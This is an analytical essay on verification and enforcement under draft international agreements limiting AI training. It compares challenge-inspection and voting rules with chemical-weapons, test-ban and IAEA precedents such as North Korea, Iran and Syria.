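After finding a data centre, inspectors need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training required far more communication between chips than running a model did. Inspectors could therefore divide the chips into small groups and restrict the connections between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could hardly train a large model together. Better methods of training across distant machines would weaken this check, which is one reason both drafts restrict research on them.

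Inspectors could also ask the operator to record all the work the chips have done. They could then rerun random pieces of it elsewhere. New START uses the same sampling principle. If 1% of the pieces are false and inspectors can recognise a false one, 300 reruns have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, because $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. To evade this check, cheats would need to leave the forbidden work out of the record altogether, so inspectors would also compare the record with the site's power use.

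The neatest solution is to have the chips report on themselves. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to do this against a capable government, and months to develop less secure versions. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. The chips' owner would be the adversary and would have plenty of time to tamper with them in private.

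*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville), is more cautious and describes tools that are still not ready to deploy. David describes himself as a non-expert, but Scher also called the research early-stage in 2025. David thinks a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

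These views are compatible. Inspectors can use 1990s technology to verify that a data centre is off. The new tools would let companies keep using it, so the missing research mainly affects how much computing an agreement would require them to give up. That loss could still make the agreement fail, because a huge number of people now use AI services and few governments would want to switch those services off.

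#### Research

Research leaves much less for an inspector to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less than eight H100s' worth of computing power. Eight H100s is half the amount a state would have to declare. Scher still expects many people to obey a ban, and estimates that the remaining research effort would be 1% to 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

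Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. He thinks informants and ordinary intelligence work would be the best way to find secret projects, and governments could start using them right away. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inside known companies, he prefers automated review, in which an AI reads all the code and reports only suspected violations. The inspectors would have to confirm that the reviewing AI was competent and had been given all the code.

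His most useful idea may be to check the training runs that the agreement still permits. A secret group that discovered a better method would want large computers to exploit it, and most large computers would be under monitoring. If a declared run used an unfamiliar method, inspectors would have good evidence of forbidden research somewhere. The two-member draft provides for checking permitted runs against a whitelist of approved techniques.

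The hardest case is a secret data centre where AI systems do the research themselves, because finding human experts would not help. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft assuming that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later this is no longer a safe assumption, and Scher now expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor how existing models are used as well as what companies train, and the draft is much less useful for monitoring use.

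#### The US-Chinese paper

The paper by Shih and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026, divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. Other research gives a rough idea of how mature each approach is.

The council could verify compliance through oversight, proof or infrastructure. Oversight by inspectors, auditors and informants is the most mature approach, because nuclear and chemical inspectors have practised it for decades. Proof is evidence that an outsider can check independently, such as a cryptographic record or a rerun of a training job. The mathematics is well developed, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole data centre with an uncooperative owner. Infrastructure means monitoring through chips and data centres. Power meters are ready to use, but chips that can resist tampering by their owners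 are probably years away. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on people at first and replace some of them with technology later.

### How much inspectors need to see

Giving inspectors more access helps them rule out more kinds of cheating, but it also lets them steal more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* says that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and Soviet leaders saw inspections as a chance for the other side to spy. Neither government based its number on a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

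The article argues that AI makes this trade-off worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them work out secrets from the same data. A record of power use that shows whether a data centre is training a model might also reveal how efficient the company's methods are.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without showing the data. A Chinese inspector could learn only that an American training run stayed below $10^{24}$ FLOP. The idea has supporters in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong favours tamper-evident records that outsiders can check without seeing a model's data. But a proof covers only the computers it runs on, so it cannot show that no other data centre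 exists.

Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise in 2004 over inspections of the enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had hidden the plant's centrifuges behind panels and refused to let inspectors see them, citing trade secrets. After months of argument, the inspectors accepted a view of the surrounding pipes and valves, which was enough because they could measure the uranium going in and coming out. Data centres have no equally good measure, because they use much the same electricity whether the work is legal or not. Limits on the network cables come closest, because an inspector can check a cable without reading what passes through it.

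### Depending on members for evidence and money

The technical body would have no intelligence service. Scher and colleagues think it would be unprecedented to give an agency one good enough to reassure states. They also think it is unnecessary, because governments that fear superintelligence will already be looking for signs of it. The IAEA has relied on its members' intelligence too, including on North Korea and Iran.

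Council members choose what evidence to share, and that evidence is sometimes wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain cited evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined the documents and announced in March 2003 that they were forgeries. It could do this because it had its own analysts and access to Iraq. An AI agency would need the same ability to check tips, with its own satellite images, chip experts and computers for testing models. It would also need its own sources to detect violations that both council members preferred to ignore, such as one by a close ally.

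Inspection on the scale of the drafts would be expensive. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so if every declared data centre had an American, a Chinese and an agency inspector on duty, each site would need fifteen. Five hundred sites would need 7,500 inspectors, about three times the IAEA's staff. At $150,000 each, they would cost roughly $1.1 billion a year. The number of sites is only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the two-member draft lets the technical body order states to gather their chips in fewer places.

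The United States and China could easily afford to fund this by themselves. Poorer states could then join at no cost, and the agency would not have to collect small contributions from nearly two hundred governments. But an agency that relied on two governments for its money would find it hard to confront either of them. An annual fee on registered chips would be a steadier source of income. Spread over 20 million chips, $1.1 billion comes to about $55 each, or less than 0.2% of what an H100 cost in 2025. The companies that own the chips would pay the fee, and neither government could cut off the agency's income by itself.

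### Military data centres

Armies and intelligence agencies will want their data centres exempted from inspection. Nuclear law allows broad exemptions for military use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their military sites outside safeguards. Other states can withdraw uranium from ordinary safeguards to fuel submarines, and Australia and Brazil have been discussing terms for this with the IAEA.

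Fully exempting military data centres from verification would ruin an AI agreement, because one with 10,000 chips can train a forbidden model in little more than a day. The two-member draft instead allows different verification methods at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find this unfair.

Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could reject any method proposed for the Pentagon's data centres, and China could do the same for its army's. They could also veto an order to switch the chips off. India and France would have no such protection. Drafters could fix this by writing into the founding text a minimum set of checks for every site, which no veto could weaken. These might include a power meter at the fence, sealed limits on the connections between groups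 of chips, and a visit twice a year to check the seals. Inspectors would learn roughly how large the site was and almost nothing about what it did. Some generals would still refuse, but an agreement that let them exempt their sites entirely would not reassure anyone.

### Sending everything to two governments

The duty to pass all information to the United States and China conflicts with other parts of the draft. Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets and to disclose an informant's identity only when strictly necessary. The same article later states that the technical body may not "filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". Read literally, this rule would require the technical body to send the Chinese government a Chinese engineer's report of a secret Chinese data centre.

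Sharing intelligence would raise the same problem. If the United States gave the technical body a satellite picture of a suspected site in China, China would receive it too, and could work out how good the satellite was. Scher and colleagues point to the usual rule among intelligence services that a service passes on shared information only with the supplier's permission. Without this rule, both governments would probably keep their best evidence to themselves.

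The clause might also extend to AI models. Developers must give the technical body copies of a model during a monitored training run if it asks for them. Another article bars governments from gaining access to models they did not train, and a lawyer would argue that this specific rule overrides the general clause. A company in Paris or Seoul might still not want to rely on that argument to protect its best model.

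The chip register is the most worrying document for other governments. It lists the location, type and number of the chips in each cluster, and how they are connected. India would have to give this information about its data centres to China, with which it has a disputed border. Since the draft also permits military strikes on AI hardware in some circumstances, the register could serve as a list of targets. The IAEA, by contrast, has a duty to protect the secrets it learns, and its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks.

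A state that dislikes this can refuse to join or, more quietly, leave some chips out of its register. Suppose that hiding a cluster carries a penalty $S$ if others find it, which happens with probability $p$, while declaring it costs the state $D$ in lost secrets. A government that thinks only of these costs will declare the cluster when

$$p \times S > D$$

If $S$ is 10 and $D$ is 2, it will declare any cluster that has more than a 20% chance of discovery. If better protection of secrets cuts $D$ to 0.5, the threshold falls to 5%. The change matters for small clusters, where the technical body depends most on honest declarations, but not for large data centres, which satellites would find anyway.

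Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for the clause, since Washington and Beijing would each suspect the technical body of hiding something for the other, and raw data would let them check. Letting the director-general filter the data would also give that official great power over what two nuclear-armed rivals believed about each other. These concerns justify giving both governments all the data about American and Chinese sites. They are a weaker reason to share every detail about Indian or French sites, although China would certainly want to know about American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi.

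Drafters could limit automatic sharing to data about the United States and China. For other states, the technical body would send both governments its conclusions and any anomalies. American and Chinese analysts could read the underlying records in a secure room at the agency but could not take copies. The draft already has a similar rule for training sites, where inspectors may not remove any data. The records in the room would exclude informants' names and intelligence that a government had supplied in confidence.

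## Deciding who can order a short-notice inspection

Resident inspectors, cameras and seals cover only the sites that a state has declared. If one government suspects another of hiding a data centre, a challenge inspection is meant to get inspectors there before the owner can clear it out. The main choice for drafters is again between an objection rule, which lets the inspection go ahead unless the council stops it, and an approval rule, which requires the council to approve it first.

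### The chemical convention's objection rule

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request an inspection of any place in another party's territory. It sends the request and the evidence for its suspicion to the executive council and the director-general at the same time. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Three-quarters of all council members must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The full rule is in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

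On a council of 41, blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, which is three-quarters of all members. Because the rule counts all members, absent states in effect support the inspection, as do the two states that cannot vote. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead when any nine of the other 39 members do not vote to block it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop of 28 experts who thought a successful vote to block an inspection extremely unlikely. Many council representatives worked in Brussels, not The Hague, and might not have reached the meeting in time.

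The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, but access to the site can take much longer. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, after they land the state has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let them in. The two sides can spend much of that time arguing over the site's boundary. The inspection then lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

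Inspectors wait longest to enter undeclared sites. They can enter a declared chemical plant within 27 hours of landing, which allows 24 hours to reach the boundary and three for a briefing. An AI agreement should instead give inspectors the fastest access to undeclared sites, because the technical body would already be monitoring the declared data centres.

### The test ban's approval rule

The 1996 test-ban treaty has a council of 51 members, and at least 30 must vote for an inspection, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If both are on the council, any 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection by staying away.

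The treaty text, published by the CTBTO (2023), gives the accused state 72 hours to explain itself and the council 96 hours to decide. Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. That is fast enough for nuclear tests because an underground explosion leaves traces that can last for weeks.

Once the inspectors are at work, the treaty switches to an objection rule. They send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. The inspectors therefore do not lose their mandate just because some of the original supporters change their minds. This rule would also suit an AI agreement, though inspecting a data centre should take less than 25 days.

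The treaty is not yet in force, so nobody has used this procedure in a real case.

### Special inspections and North Korea

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, without a request from any government, if it decides that a state's declarations and its own routine inspections do not give it enough information. Staff at the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, cannot do the same, because only states can start an investigation, as the agency reminded its members (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA still needs the inspected state's agreement to visit additional places. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can decide, normally by a simple majority, that access is essential and urgent, and call on the state to grant it.

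The IAEA's best-known attempt to carry out a special inspection was in North Korea. In 1992 the government told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and inspecting them might have settled the matter. The director-general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military.

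Blix showed the photographs to the board, which backed him on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got into the two sites on the terms Blix had asked for.

Scher and colleagues rightly cite the North Korean case as a precedent for an agency acting on intelligence from its members. The case also shows the limits of any voting rule, because North Korea kept the inspectors out even though the board supported the inspection. The vote came 16 days after Blix's request, which would be far too long for a data centre.

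### How the two-member draft reverses its model

Under the two-member draft, any party can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The technical body's analysts can also prompt the council to consider one. The council may ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. An inspection needs consensus, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the council's call. Both the inspected party and the requesting party must approve the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year in its territory.

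Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They kept the right to request an inspection and set a much shorter deadline for access, but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, an accused state can stop an inspection only if 31 other governments vote against it, whereas under the draft, the United States or China can block an inspection of itself without any other government's support.

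The clause on inspectors gives the accused state a second chance to block an inspection, because it could reject every inspector proposed. Drafters could fix this by letting states object when the technical body adds someone to its list of inspectors, but not after the council has called an inspection. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision, so a member that did not want to veto an inspection openly could delay it by repeatedly asking for more information.

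Other states have much less protection. India could not vote on an inspection of an Indian site, though an American ally with a secret cluster could hope the United States would veto one.

Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical part of the agreement, because without a credible threat of detection each party may fear that its rivals will cheat. The veto weakens that threat for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Defenders of the draft could reply that vetoing an inspection would itself suggest a country had something to hide, and that American and Chinese intelligence services would keep watching the site.

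How much a veto reveals depends on how often innocent states would use one. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China is cheating, and that a guilty government would always veto. If an innocent government would also veto half the time, to protect military secrets, a veto raises the probability of cheating to only

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 33\%$$

If an innocent government would veto only one time in ten, the figure is 71%. Good protection for secrets therefore makes a veto more informative, because innocent governments have less reason to use one.

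The fifteen-member draft requires only a majority, according to *Article III*. It does not bar the accused state from voting, but that state would need seven others to vote no with it to block an inspection.

The chemical convention's rule would protect inspections even more strongly in a council of fifteen. Stopping an inspection would take twelve votes, and only thirteen members could vote if the accuser and the accused both had seats. Any two of those thirteen could ensure the inspection went ahead by not voting to stop it. In a council of two, neither member could vote when one accused the other, so every request would go ahead, as it would under reverse consensus.

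### A hidden cluster under four rules

Suppose the United States suspects that an undeclared building in China contains 2,000 H100 chips, a fifth of the cluster size that satellites reliably find. At the per-chip rate used earlier for 16 chips, this cluster would take just under six days to reach the forbidden $10^{24}$ FLOP. The table assumes that both countries sit on the council and that every member attends.

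| | Votes needed | Can China vote? | Hours from request to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical convention** | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | No | Up to 120, if inspectors land 12 hours after the request |
| **Test-ban treaty** | 30 of 51 to approve it | No | Up to 144 to reach China, and more to reach the site |
| **Two-member draft** | Both members to approve it | Yes | 24 after approval, with no deadline for approval |
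| **Fifteen-member draft** | 8 of 15 to approve it | Yes | About 48, if the council takes 24 hours to seek consensus and access takes another 24 |

Under the test ban's timetable, a training run that began when the United States made its request could finish before the inspectors landed. Under the chemical weapons timetable, the run could be about 85% complete when they got inside. The two-member draft gives inspectors the fastest access after approval, but China would probably never approve. If the United States first used the draft's dispute procedure, China would have five days to answer before the council took up the matter. In that case, the inspectors might need 144 hours to get in, even with China's consent.

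The owner could use the delay to move the chips. Two thousand H100s fit into 250 standard servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, so a few lorries could carry them. If ten pairs of workers each removed one server an hour, they would need 25 hours. Inspectors who arrived within 24 hours might therefore find some of the servers still in the building, but 120 hours would be ample time to remove them all. The empty racks, cooling system and power supply of about 2 megawatts would be harder to hide, but they would show only that the building had once held computers.

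The model itself is much easier to remove. Operators can stop a training run in seconds and delete the records in minutes. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in a common format, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors may be unable to tell what a wiped computer was used to train, whereas chemical weapons work leaves residues in pipes and soil.

The chemical convention would do little to stop someone from leaving with that drive. Its inspectors may check lorries at the exits, but not the people leaving or their private cars. Before the inspectors reach the site, the host itself may record the traffic. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this arrangement "utterly lacking in credibility". The two-member draft is better here, because it lets officials from a party watch the site during the 24 hours and inspect any person or vehicle that leaves. But they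 could not stop the owner from sending the model out over the internet.

Drafters could require the host, as soon as it receives notice, to disconnect the site from outside networks, preserve all records and leave the hardware in place. Staff already in the country could reach the exits within hours. The workshop recommended a similar advance team for chemical inspections, with one person for each entrance plus one spare. These measures would not help if the host learned of the request days before the obligation began, as a host with a seat on the council would under the two-member draft. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore start when the request is made, not when the council approves it.

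### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had instead requested other missions, in countries including Syria, Britain, Malaysia and Ukraine.

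Deterrence may partly explain the lack of requests, since a government that expects inspectors at short notice may decide not to keep a secret stockpile. But it does not explain why governments that publicly accuse others of cheating don't request inspections. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without asking for an inspection, and Cuba had made accusations about the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

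Fear of retaliation better explains those cases. A state that sends inspectors into a rival's military base can expect a request to visit one of its own. Governments also worry about exposing their intelligence sources, since a convincing request may reveal how they found the site.

An inspection may also produce only weak evidence, or none. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it, even though it may have moved the evidence. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled chemical munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. A government might hesitate to risk a diplomatic crisis over discrepancies alone.

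Requesting an inspection has probably become politically harder because nobody has done it. If inspections happened every month, they would be routine, but the first in almost three decades would be a serious accusation. Some officials already worried in 2002 that the procedure would lose its power to deter unless somebody used it.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. An inspection would have been less dangerous than an attack, but Syria might have delayed or obstructed it.

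Governments still prefer milder steps. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France and other states asked the council in March 2026 to obtain clarification from another party. The accused state has ten days to answer such a request. In November Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. A challenge inspection would be of limited use there because it suits a fixed site better than a moving front line.

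A procedure that nobody uses also becomes harder to use. In May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 parties had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country. Twenty had given no usable information about visas, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. A 12-hour notice period is of little use if inspectors are still waiting for visas. An AI agreement could require states to make these arrangements before they join, and require a practice inspection in each large state every year.

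An AI council might be less reluctant to use short-notice inspections than the OPCW has been. If governments believed that a secret training run could kill everyone, they would have a stronger reason to accept a diplomatic quarrel. But the United States and China would fear retaliation at least as much as OPCW members do, since each would be exposing its most valuable companies to inspection.

### Preventing abuse

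A state could use inspections to steal secrets, disrupt a competitor or embarrass a rival. The chemical convention mostly deals with this after the inspection, when its council reviews whether the accuser abused the right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty has stronger penalties. If its council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to make requests or bar it from the council for a time.

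The test ban also requires a state to base its inspection request on readings from the treaty's monitoring network or technical information from its own satellites and sensors, so an informant's word is not enough. This rule suits explosions, which instruments can detect from far away, but it would be a mistake in an AI agreement, where an engineer who has worked inside a secret data centre may be the best source.

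The two-member draft requires "credible information" but does not define it, and sets no penalty for a bad request. A penalty is hardly necessary while the accused member can veto the request. If drafters removed the veto, they would need a way to screen requests, such as a panel of technical staff that could reject a request within 12 hours if the evidence was plainly false or irrelevant.

#### Limits inside the site

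The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through "managed access", under which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see. The host can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and turn off displays. It can also let the inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

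Britain tested this at its own government sites. John Walker, of the Foreign Office, told the 2002 workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access if staff prepared it carefully. This is encouraging for inspections of military data centres, although a trial by a cooperative government is easier than an inspection by a rival.

Some of these protections would need changing for AI. Logging off a computer in a chemical plant hides commercial data that inspectors can usually do without, but in a data centre the inspectors come to inspect the computers themselves. A better rule would let the host hide a model's contents, but not the records of how much computation the model used or which chips worked together.

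Too much protection can make a test useless. The OPCW's chemical analysis equipment used software that hid part of each result. At its strictest setting, it reported only whether a listed chemical was present, so the chemist could not tell how good the match was or whether the machine was working properly. Tucker suggests doing the full analysis in front of the host instead. AI inspectors could analyze a site's computing records the same way. They would also need specialists in examining computers for evidence, which the OPCW neither had nor recruited for in 2002.

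Domestic law can slow access too. The US government must get a criminal warrant for each owner of a site who refuses entry. A data centre may involve a landlord, a cloud company and an AI developer, so the government could need three warrants within the draft's 24 hours. In 1998 Congress went further and let the President refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so the law restored a veto that the United States had given up in the treaty. An AI agreement should not take effect until each party has suitable warrant procedures and no national security exception in its domestic law.

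#### Annual caps

A cap on inspections protects companies from constant disruption, but the two-member draft sets it at 20 a year for every country, whatever its size. The United States, with most of the world's AI computing power, would have the same cap as Luxembourg. Changing the cap requires consensus, so the United States could also block an increase as its data centres multiplied.

An annual cap on the inspections a state must accept has another weakness under an objection rule. China could ask a friendly government to request 20 inspections of harmless Chinese sites in January, which would leave none for the rest of the year. The test-ban treaty has a similar gap. No state has to accept two inspections at once, so a friendly request could block others for up to 130 days, the longest an inspection can last. This tactic is difficult under the test ban because an inspection needs 30 votes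 to go ahead, but an AI council without an approval rule would lack that protection.

Drafters could instead give each party its own quota of inspections. The United States and China, for example, might each get ten a year in the other's territory, without having to present evidence or seek the council's approval. New START gave each side a similar right at declared bases, and neither had to accuse the other of anything before a visit. Extending that right to undeclared sites would be a much larger concession, but regular inspections would make each one seem less like an accusation. A government could also check an informant's tip during one of several routine inspections without revealing which one the tip had prompted.

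## Handling violations, deadlock and withdrawal

When inspections or satellite images reveal something suspicious, somebody has to decide whether it is a violation and what should follow. The two-member draft gives that decision to the council but also lets any party use force without waiting for the council to decide.

### From a complaint to a finding

Under Article XI of the draft, a party that suspects another of a violation notifies the accused state, the director-general and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, and they think even five may be too long. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council, which can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed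 technical sessions and recommend a solution.

If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, or order the state to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include military force. Sanctions and force depend on other governments, which may ignore the council.

The draft sets no deadline for the finding, and the deadlines for the steps before it are already slow for AI. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100 chips reach the forbidden $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 28 hours, so a run could finish before the accused state even had to acknowledge the complaint. Diplomats can hardly work much faster, but drafters could have the training run paused while they work. The technical body can already order a pause if its monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying capabilities, and drafters could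 extend that power to any declared site named in a credible complaint. A company paused by mistake for five days would lose some money but keep its model.

The two-member council can find a violation only by consensus, so the United States or China can block a finding against itself. In the fifteen-member draft, eight members could make the finding over the accused state's objection. The two-member council has much more power over other states than over its own members. If the United States and China agreed that a French company had broken the rules, they could order France to surrender the company's chips.

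### Force first, review afterwards

Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions, which include sabotage, military strikes and the seizure of chip clusters. A party may act before the project has begun if it is imminent, and may target non-parties as well as parties.

Under the article, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and force should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state should first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

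The emergency exception would probably cover most cases, because sanctions take years to work and a large training run takes days or weeks. The draft's definitions make an attack even easier to justify, because they treat any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A laboratory that retrained an old model with slightly more than $10^{23}$ FLOP would meet that definition, and only the necessity and proportionality requirements would protect it from attack. Drafters could reserve this presumption for runs far above the limits.

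Most arms-control agreements leave threats of this kind unstated. Scher and colleagues state theirs for two reasons. They consider deterrence core to the agreement, and a government is less likely to risk a violation if it knows how others will respond. Stating the power also lets drafters attach conditions to it. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. MIRI presents the whole draft as a way to avert war, since inspections and a dispute procedure give frightened governments something to try before they attack.

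The draft's legal basis for using force is weak. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept a strike on a programme that might become dangerous later. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The parties could agree not to retaliate against each other, but they cannot make that promise on behalf of a state that never joined.

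The threat is also least believable against the states that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. An American president would take a far greater risk by bombing a data centre in China, and Chinese leaders know this. A small chance of catastrophic war might still deter them, but it is also a reason not to put the threat into a treaty.

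The council's review after an attack gives it some control over a smaller state that attacks another, since the United States and China could together impose penalties. It has almost no control if one of those two attacks the other, because of the veto. China would say that an American strike did not meet the article's conditions, and would then consider itself free to retaliate.

The council might not even be able to end the action. Under Article XII, an attack must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, but the draft does not specify who issues the certificate. If the council does, the attacker could veto it. The article's other conditions for stopping, which include verified surrender or destruction of the chips, also require someone to verify them. Drafters could have the technical body issue the certificate and exempt that decision from the veto.

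### Iran before and after the strikes

On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its activities and, when it refused, imposed sanctions that Russia and China voted for. Iran kept enriching uranium, but the pressure helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection.

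On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The vote did not authorise Israel's attack, which Israel had prepared long before. But Iranian officials accused the agency of clearing the way for it, and the timing made the accusation easy to believe in Tehran.

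The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026. Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over two months later.

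The attackers destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran can say where the enriched uranium is. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade and potentially enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They were due to make their first visit to a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

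The board referred Iran to the Security Council a second time on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral and joined Iran in stating that it had no legal basis, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action by the Council unlikely. Russia and China could not prevent the Council from meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access at the October meeting, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

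Iran did not then grant access. In November it told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again that February. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

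The board used the same procedure in 2006 and 2026. The first referral led to sanctions and the second to no action, because the five permanent members of the Security Council largely agreed only the first time. An AI council that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would have the same problem, since the United States and China both have vetoes there.

The 2025 strikes set back Iran's enrichment, which is a point in favour of Protective Actions, but they also ended the monitoring that would have shown by how much. A strike on a data centre could do the same, since the owner could move surviving chips to an unknown site and would probably keep a copy of the model. Article XII requires a Protective Action to end once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone, yet the attack itself may make verification impossible. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring the acting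 state's public statement to offer terms for the inspectors' return, including a promise not to strike while they are working.

### Syria and the power to name a culprit

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and later used the weapons it had promised to give up. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

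In late 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the inquiry. It cast the first veto on 24 October, two days before the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It cast the last on 17 November, blocking an extension of just 30 days, and the inquiry closed.

Other governments then moved the task to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. The OPCW's conference approved the move in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, and the staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. A year later it concluded that an air force helicopter had also dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqeb.

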